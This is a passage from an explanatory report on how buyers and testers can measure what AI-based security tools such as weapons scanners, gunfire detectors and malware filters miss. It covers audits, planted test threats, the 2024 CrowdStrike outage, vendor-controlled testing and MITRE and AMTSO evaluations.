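The two estimates add up to 990 misses. Dividing the 26 malicious emails found by the 3,000 checked, and applying that rate to all the emails, would give almost 8,700. That is too high because the sample contains a much larger share of borderline emails. The second group matters even though only one malicious email was found in it, because an attack that fools the model completely, like Skylight's on Cylance, will score well below the threshold.

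Random audits work badly when threats are very rare. A school that searched 20 students a day, chosen at random from those who had set off no alarm, would make 3,600 searches in a 180-day school year. If it found no weapons, the 95% upper bound on the rate of armed students among those who set off no alarm would be about one in 1,200, or almost one a day in a school of 1,000. Searching students who have given no cause for suspicion also raises legal and ethical objections that don't apply to opening a file in a sandbox.

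An audit can find only the misses that the second check recognises. If analysts recognise half of the malicious emails they examine, the audit will find half of the misses. The sample must also come from everything the tool was supposed to examine. SoundThinking could have experts listen again to a random sample of the sounds it dismissed, but that sample would not include gunshots the microphones never picked up. In Manhattan in 2022, such gunshots outnumbered wrongly dismissed ones in every month but one.

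### Planting test threats

When real threats are too rare to find by sampling, a buyer can add known ones. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, using a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message explains that it was a test; otherwise, the software records a miss.

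A buyer who sends a known number of test threats through a tool can estimate its miss rate without knowing how common real attacks are. If a company sends 100 test phishing emails through its filter and eight reach an inbox, the estimated miss rate is 8%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 15%. At that rate, if the filter caught 460 real phishing emails in the same period, about 500 probably arrived (460 / 0.92) and about 40 got through.

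That last step assumes that real phishing emails are as hard to detect as the test ones, so testers should keep replacing the test emails and add examples based on recent misses.

Where the test threat enters the system also determines which parts are tested. A projected image is added after the X-ray machine has scanned the bag, so it tests the screener but not the machine. Likewise, inserting a picture of a gun into a school's video feed would test the software and the people who review its alerts, but it could not reveal a badly placed camera, which a drill with a replica gun could do.

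Frequent test threats may lead screeners to miss fewer real weapons, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something. The miss rate measured during testing is therefore a poor guide to the rate before testing began, but the possible improvement is a good reason to keep testing.

### Comparing independent detectors

A second detector can reveal some of the first one's misses. Suppose detector A finds 80 malicious files, detector B finds 60, and 48 files are on both lists. A caught 48 of B's 60 files, so its estimated detection rate is 80%. If A found 80% of all the malicious files, there were about 100. Together the two detectors found 92, which leaves about eight that both missed. In general, if A finds *a* threats, B finds *b* and both find *m*, then

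Estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, but it works only if the detectors miss things independently. Two antivirus products trained on similar files tend to miss the same malware, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate of what both missed is too low. Joyce and colleagues' study included malware that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, which shows the risk of relying on agreement between similar tools.

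For gunfire, 911 calls are a fairly independent way to find shootings that a detector missed. ShotSpotter alerted police to 89 confirmed shootings in June 2023 that callers also reported. Calculating its detection rate for called-in shootings also requires the number it missed. The audit doesn't give that number for June, but with 940 alerts and a contract score above 90%, there can have been at most 104 reported misses. If callers reported all of them, ShotSpotter detected at least 89 of 193 called-in shootings, or 46%, so its contract score could be above 90% even if it detected less than half of them.

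The true detection rate may have been much higher, since 104 is the largest number of misses consistent with the score. New York could have published the exact figure, because the police already report each miss to the company.

### Tracing incidents back

When a threat is discovered some other way, investigators can trace whether it got past the tool and why. In Utica, the school district learned of three misses because three students told staff they had carried knives through Evolv's scanners. Such cases can't give a miss rate, because most misses are never discovered, but they can reveal a cause that a random audit would take years to find.

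This works only if the tool's records show the time, score, threshold and software version for each item, and any period when the tool was offline. For a camera system, the records should also show which cameras were connected and where they pointed. The public still has conflicting explanations of the missed gun at Antioch partly because these details haven't been published.

Misses are easier to trace in stored files and emails, because a company can scan last month's passed items again with the latest version of the tool, which may recognise newer malware. Any item it now flags is a possible miss, and the company can check whether anyone opened it. The new version will still pass whatever it can't recognise, so this gives a minimum count. Keeping people's emails or camera footage for months also creates a privacy risk, so the company needs to decide in advance what to keep and when to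 delete it.

### Trying out a new version

Each update can change a tool's miss rate, so earlier measurements may no longer apply. Vendors can test a new version on live data in shadow mode, where the old version continues to make the decisions while the new one examines the same items and only records what it would have done.

Shadow mode saves work because analysts can concentrate on files where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 400 of a million files, analysts can check those 400 and count how many threats each version caught that the other missed. This check doesn't reveal threats that both versions missed, so analysts still need random audits or test threats for those.

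The next step is a staged release, in which the vendor gives the update to a small group of customers, waits, and then extends it to larger groups. If something goes wrong, the vendor returns everyone to the previous version (a rollback). The first group may need to be fairly large to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one computer in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 computers.

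### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The update contained rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike sends out separately to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. Falcon uses AI models to detect threats, but they did not cause the crash.

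In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule with 21 fields, each to be compared with a piece of data from the computer. The program that applied the rules received only 20 pieces of data. This did no harm at first because every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which allowed any value, so the program never tried to read the missing data. One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

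Several checks had failed to catch the mismatch. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so they could not have exposed the fault. The validator, a separate program that checked new rules before release, was built on the assumption that the computer would supply 21 pieces of data. Four earlier sets of rules had worked normally, and CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists that record among the reasons for trusting the new ones. But none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part of the program.

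CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests each field with specific values and tests every new set of rules, not just the first of its type. It releases rules in stages, waits after each stage, and rolls them back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install them.

Staged release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the damage from faults nobody thought to test for. But a rollback can't easily reach a computer that crashes every time it starts, so the first group has to be small. Waiting between stages leaves other customers without the new rules for longer, which could matter during a fast-moving attack. A vendor might reasonably shorten the wait in an emergency, but even a brief first stage would have exposed a fault that crashed computers so quickly.

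A drop in detection is much harder to notice than a crash. CrowdStrike says staged release can limit problems such as crashes, surges of false positives and poor performance. Customers would soon complain about any of these, but probably not about an update that missed more malware. In the malware example at the start, a fall in the detection rate from 99% to 89% would reduce daily alarms from 10,098 to 10,088, a difference nobody would notice from the alarms alone.

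Vendors can reveal such a fall by including test threats in every stage. Out of 200 test threats, a version that detects 99% would miss about two, and one that detects 89% would miss about 22. The set should include threats that earlier versions missed, so that an old fault can't return unnoticed, and some new ones that the developers haven't seen.

Customers need to repeat a shorter version of this test after their own changes too. Moving a camera, raising a threshold or sending alerts to different staff can cause misses even when the vendor has changed nothing.

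## Who should test these tools, and what should be published?

If a school measures its scanner's miss rate, the result would be useful to every other customer of the same vendor. Whether those customers see it depends on who ran the test and who controls the results.

| Who tests | Who chooses the test items | Who can withhold the results | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | Choose easy items and advertise the best figure |
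| A laboratory the vendor pays | The laboratory, sometimes with the vendor's help | The vendor, if the contract allows it | Keep the client |
| The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, within public records laws | Find faults before paying, defend the purchase afterwards |
| An independent laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory | Keep enough vendors taking part |
| A government agency | The agency | The agency, within public records laws | Avoid exposing weaknesses in important services |

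Vendors know their products best, and their own tests can find faults before anyone relies on the product. But outsiders see only what the vendor releases. CurvePoint's figure of 95% accuracy for its Wi-Fi sensor came from its own laboratory. Evolv paid for the stadium test of its scanner and then released a version of the report that left out the failures. Buyers can disclose just as little. The New York police summed up their subway pilot in four sentences.

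Government testers have no product to sell, but they often test a whole organisation. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained high-level control of two organisations' networks, and that only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. Such a test is realistic because it covers people and procedures as well as software, but this also means that other customers of the software can't tell whether the product or the staff missed the attack.

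A vendor that can withhold results can make a mediocre product look good even if every test is honest. Suppose a laboratory certifies any product that catches at least 95 of 100 threats in a test, and a vendor's product catches 90% of all threats. The product would pass a single test about 6% of the time. If the vendor pays for ten private tests with fresh samples, it has about a 45% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise.

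### When only the winners appear

Independent laboratories choose their own samples, but most need vendors to enter. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) describes a test of products that watch company computers for intruders, using a simulated attack in 14 stages. The laboratory names only the nine products it certified and gives the other vendors private feedback, so a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. It also doesn't say how many products entered. A certificate earned by nine products out of 30 would be much more valuable than one earned by nine out of ten, which would suggest an easy test or a strong field.

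SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) has a different weakness, in that buyers can't use its top award to choose between products. The London laboratory gave the award to all six products it tested from April to June 2026, with total accuracy ratings of 99% or 100%. The products may well be that good against the threats in the test. The more detailed ratings are a little more useful to buyers, since protection scores ranged from 96% for Microsoft to 100% for Broadcom, CrowdStrike and Kaspersky.

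### The AMTSO standard

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit whose members include antivirus vendors and testing laboratories. Its standard sets rules for how vendors and laboratories treat each other. The current version is 1.3, according to AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026). The rules below come from version 1.2, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), so some details may have changed.

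- The laboratory must give vendors its test plan at least five business days before it starts, including how it will collect and check its malware samples.
- A vendor may ask to be left out, but the laboratory can refuse unless its plan offered that choice.
- A vendor that registers as a "participant" must disclose any feature that prevents accurate testing. It must also disclose any important difference between the product in the test and the one customers get, because some vendors might submit a specially tuned "golden sample".
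- In return, participants can check how the laboratory has configured their product and publish comments on the results.
- The final report must disclose who funded the test, any conflicts of interest, and whether whoever commissioned the test supplied or selected the samples.

Evolv's customers would have learned from these disclosures who paid for the stadium test. But AMTSO states that its standard does not assure the accuracy of results. A laboratory could follow every rule and still use too few samples to estimate a miss rate.

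The standard also makes selective publication possible. AMTSO doesn't certify private tests, and a laboratory can withdraw a public test from the certification process at any time. If the laboratory never publishes that test, AMTSO removes the test plan from its website. If AMTSO kept these plans online, buyers could see how many tests had been abandoned.

Laboratories may also allow only participants or paying clients to dispute results. Suppose two products each miss 10 of 100 samples, and one vendor persuades the laboratory to discard four of its misses as invalid. That product now scores 90 out of 96, or 94%, while its equally good competitor stays at 90%. AMTSO requires laboratories to state clearly when only some vendors could dispute results.

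The right to test without a vendor's cooperation matters in practice. In a test listed in AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), only Avast and Avira registered as participants, but the laboratory also tested products from six other vendors, including Microsoft and ESET.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a Texas testing company, to stop a report that gave its Falcon software a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike argued that the testing was faulty and incomplete. TechTarget reports that the judge refused to block the report and NSS Labs published it, but that under a later settlement NSS Labs retracted the results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. Buyers had therefore relied for some time on a warning that the tester later withdrew. The case supports a vendor's right to challenge evidence, but it's a poor argument for letting vendors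 veto publication, because a flawed test by a friendly laboratory would never have come under such scrutiny.

NSS Labs also sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, alleging that the vendors were using the standard to boycott it. Vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO, according to Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*. In 2019 a judge dismissed the claims, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case, so no court examined how the vendors had behaved. TechTarget reports that the company had also complained about software licences that forbid customers to test a product without the vendor's permission. A buyer who accepts such a clause may be unable to run trials that would show what the product misses.

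### The MITRE evaluations

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, also runs ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, and has used it to test security products since 2019. Each year its staff choose real hacking groups, copy their methods on a test network and record what each product detects. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, vendors enter voluntarily. MITRE publishes the results but doesn't rank the products.

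Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls MITRE's evaluation "a kind of open-book test", because MITRE announces the threat beforehand and vendors can adjust their products during the test. The table shows Techzine's figures.

| Year | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | About two thirds of vendors below 50% |
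| 2025 | 11 | Average almost 100% |

Techzine attributes the 2025 jump to the departure of weaker vendors. That can only be part of the explanation, because some of the vendors that left had reported excellent results, and their absence should have lowered the average. SentinelOne had detected 108 of 109 attack steps in 2022, and Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% in each of the two rounds before it withdrew. Better preparation or an easier test could also have raised the average, and MITRE warns against comparing years because the simulated attackers change.

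Some vendors also changed their settings to suit the test. In 2024 MITRE added more harmless activity to the network and began recording how many alerts each product raised. Techzine reports that some vendors responded by raising alerts for all kinds of harmless activity. This is equivalent to lowering the alert threshold for the test, and a company that used the same settings would overwhelm its analysts with false alarms.

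CrowdStrike (2025) advertised its result in the 2025 round as "100% detection and 100% protection" with no false positives. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that any vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only flattering results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition. The lack of false positives is some evidence that CrowdStrike's tool didn't flag everything, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much harmless activity the test contained.

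### Why three large vendors withdrew

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave similar reasons. Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and new products (Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*), and SentinelOne (2025) wanted to prioritise product and engineering work.

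Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time, but he also accepted some blame in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He said MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE had also stopped holding an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security, although CrowdStrike took part that year and advertised its result.

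A vendor that already advertises a 100% score has little to gain from another round of testing and could lose its perfect record. Although nobody has shown that this influenced any of the three companies, every voluntary test has this weakness. Buyers learn little from an easy test, but vendors can withdraw if the test gets harder.

In February 2026 MITRE formed an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme (MITRE (2026)). MITRE promised that the 2026 evaluations would have a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results", according to MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026). If it keeps that promise, vendors will find it harder to advertise different readings of the same data.

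Meanwhile, some vendors have joined a competing test. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs announced its PIVOT programme on 15 September 2026, with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the entrants. Testers follow each simulated attack from beginning to end and record how far it gets, which distinguishes a product that stops an intruder from one that raises an alert while the intruder carries on.

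Vendors will find it harder to tune their products for SE Labs' PIVOT test than for MITRE's evaluations, because SE Labs keeps the names of the simulated hacking groups secret until testing ends (SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*). The results are due in January 2027. Vendors see their products' weaknesses before publication, which helps them fix those weaknesses, but it would be a problem if a vendor with a bad result could then withdraw. Buyers should therefore check whether all the entrants announced in September appear in the final report.

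### Should miss rates be public?

The strongest reason to publish miss rates is that buyers can't otherwise tell whether a better product is worth its price. School systems in Maryland reported paying about $100,000 for each walk-through scanner with AI and $17,500 for each one without it, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Without miss rates for both, a district can't know what the extra $82,500 buys. Vendors also have less reason to reduce misses if customers can't see the improvement.

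Publishing a tool's failures can also warn other customers. If Utica's school board had seen the full stadium report before it bought Evolv's scanners, it could at least have asked how well they detected knives.

Vendors object that publishing detailed results helps attackers. This is a good argument for withholding the exact weapon that got through, how someone carried it, or the changes that made a malicious file look harmless. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a miss rate, because knowing that a scanner misses 42% of large knives doesn't tell anyone how to be sure of getting one past it. A published rate could still weaken deterrence, because a student who believes the scanner catches everything may leave a knife at home.

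Secrecy protects people less when attackers can easily experiment with the tool. Malware authors can often obtain the antivirus product and test their files on it, so hiding its miss rate mostly hides it from customers. Students in Utica walked through the scanner and found out that it missed knives. Secrecy may do more good against someone planning a single attack on an unfamiliar building, who has fewer chances to learn what the tool misses.

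Another objection is that a score from one site may mislead buyers elsewhere. False alarm rates vary widely between sites, as Evolv's did between the New York subway and Jacobi hospital. Detection rates for a given weapon should vary less if the scanner, software and sensitivity setting are the same, since the weapon doesn't change with the crowd. A central laboratory could therefore measure how often scanners miss weapons at each setting, and each school could measure its own false alarms. This wouldn't work for gun-detecting cameras, because the chance of a miss depends on where each school's cameras point.

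Published scores can also lead vendors to tune their products for the test, as their settings in the 2024 MITRE round showed. This would be harder if testers reported misses and false alarms together, using the settings that customers receive.

### Partial disclosure

One compromise is to give a full report to buyers who agree to keep it confidential and publish a shorter summary for everyone else. As Evolv's edited stadium report showed, a summary is useful only if the tester controls what goes into it. The summary should give the number of trials and misses for each broad type of threat, the software version, the settings and who paid for the test. It can leave out details that would help someone repeat a miss.

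In a related arrangement under PIVOT, SE Labs gives its evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester, who can check its conclusions before publication. Outside checking makes a summary more credible without giving every reader the details of each attack.

Researchers who find a specific weakness can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Skylight skipped the first two steps with Cylance. A deadline for the fix is important because without one, a vendor could delay publication forever by never finishing.

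Coordinated disclosure is harder when no complete fix exists. A software company can patch a coding error in days, but a scanner that can't distinguish a knife from a binder may need a different sensor. The vendor can then warn customers privately and suggest another safeguard, such as a bag search, before the public learns of the problem. A public warning can also be useful without explaining how to exploit the flaw, as CERT/CC's notice on Cylance was.

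### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to resist manipulated inputs, according to NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*. The Act also requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which buyers receive but the public may not see.

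The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the main group of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so vendors need to check the date in the current text. The technical details are also unsettled, because CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, was still a draft in May.

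Few of the failed tools described above clearly fall into the high-risk group. That group includes some facial recognition, but its education category covers uses such as admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams, not weapons screening. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, so most malware detectors and email filters probably fall outside the group. The Act also doesn't apply to an American school that buys an American scanner.

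In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The voluntary commitment could lead to closer checks on companies whose language models review code or scan for malware, but it doesn't cover security vendors that build products on those models. Evolv, Omnilert and SoundThinking aren't among the six.

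The FTC's order against Evolv comes closer to a duty to test, because it requires the company to have reliable evidence for its claims about the scanner. But it binds only Evolv, and a similar order would not require evidence from a vendor that makes no measurable claims. The lawsuits against Omnilert could also encourage testing if the courts find that the company should have warned schools about its software's limits.

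Maryland's study deals most directly with schools. A 2025 state law required the Maryland Center for School Safety to study ways to detect weapons in middle and high schools. According to the center's interim report, three of the state's 24 school systems used walk-through scanners with AI every day, and four used AI to look for guns on camera. Six more were considering the camera software, and none was considering the AI scanners. The final report was due on 1 December 2026.

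The law requires a study but doesn't require each product to be tested before a school uses it. The centre planned to collect existing evaluations of how well the technologies work, and the interim report names no products or vendors. The law also keeps the information collected from schools out of the public record. That protects individual buildings, but the state could still publish combined results for each product. If the three systems with AI scanners used the same model and setting, and each ran 100 passes with test knives, they would have 300 passes in total. If the scanners missed none, that would be enough to support a miss rate under 1% for those knives, and no school would need to reveal its own results.
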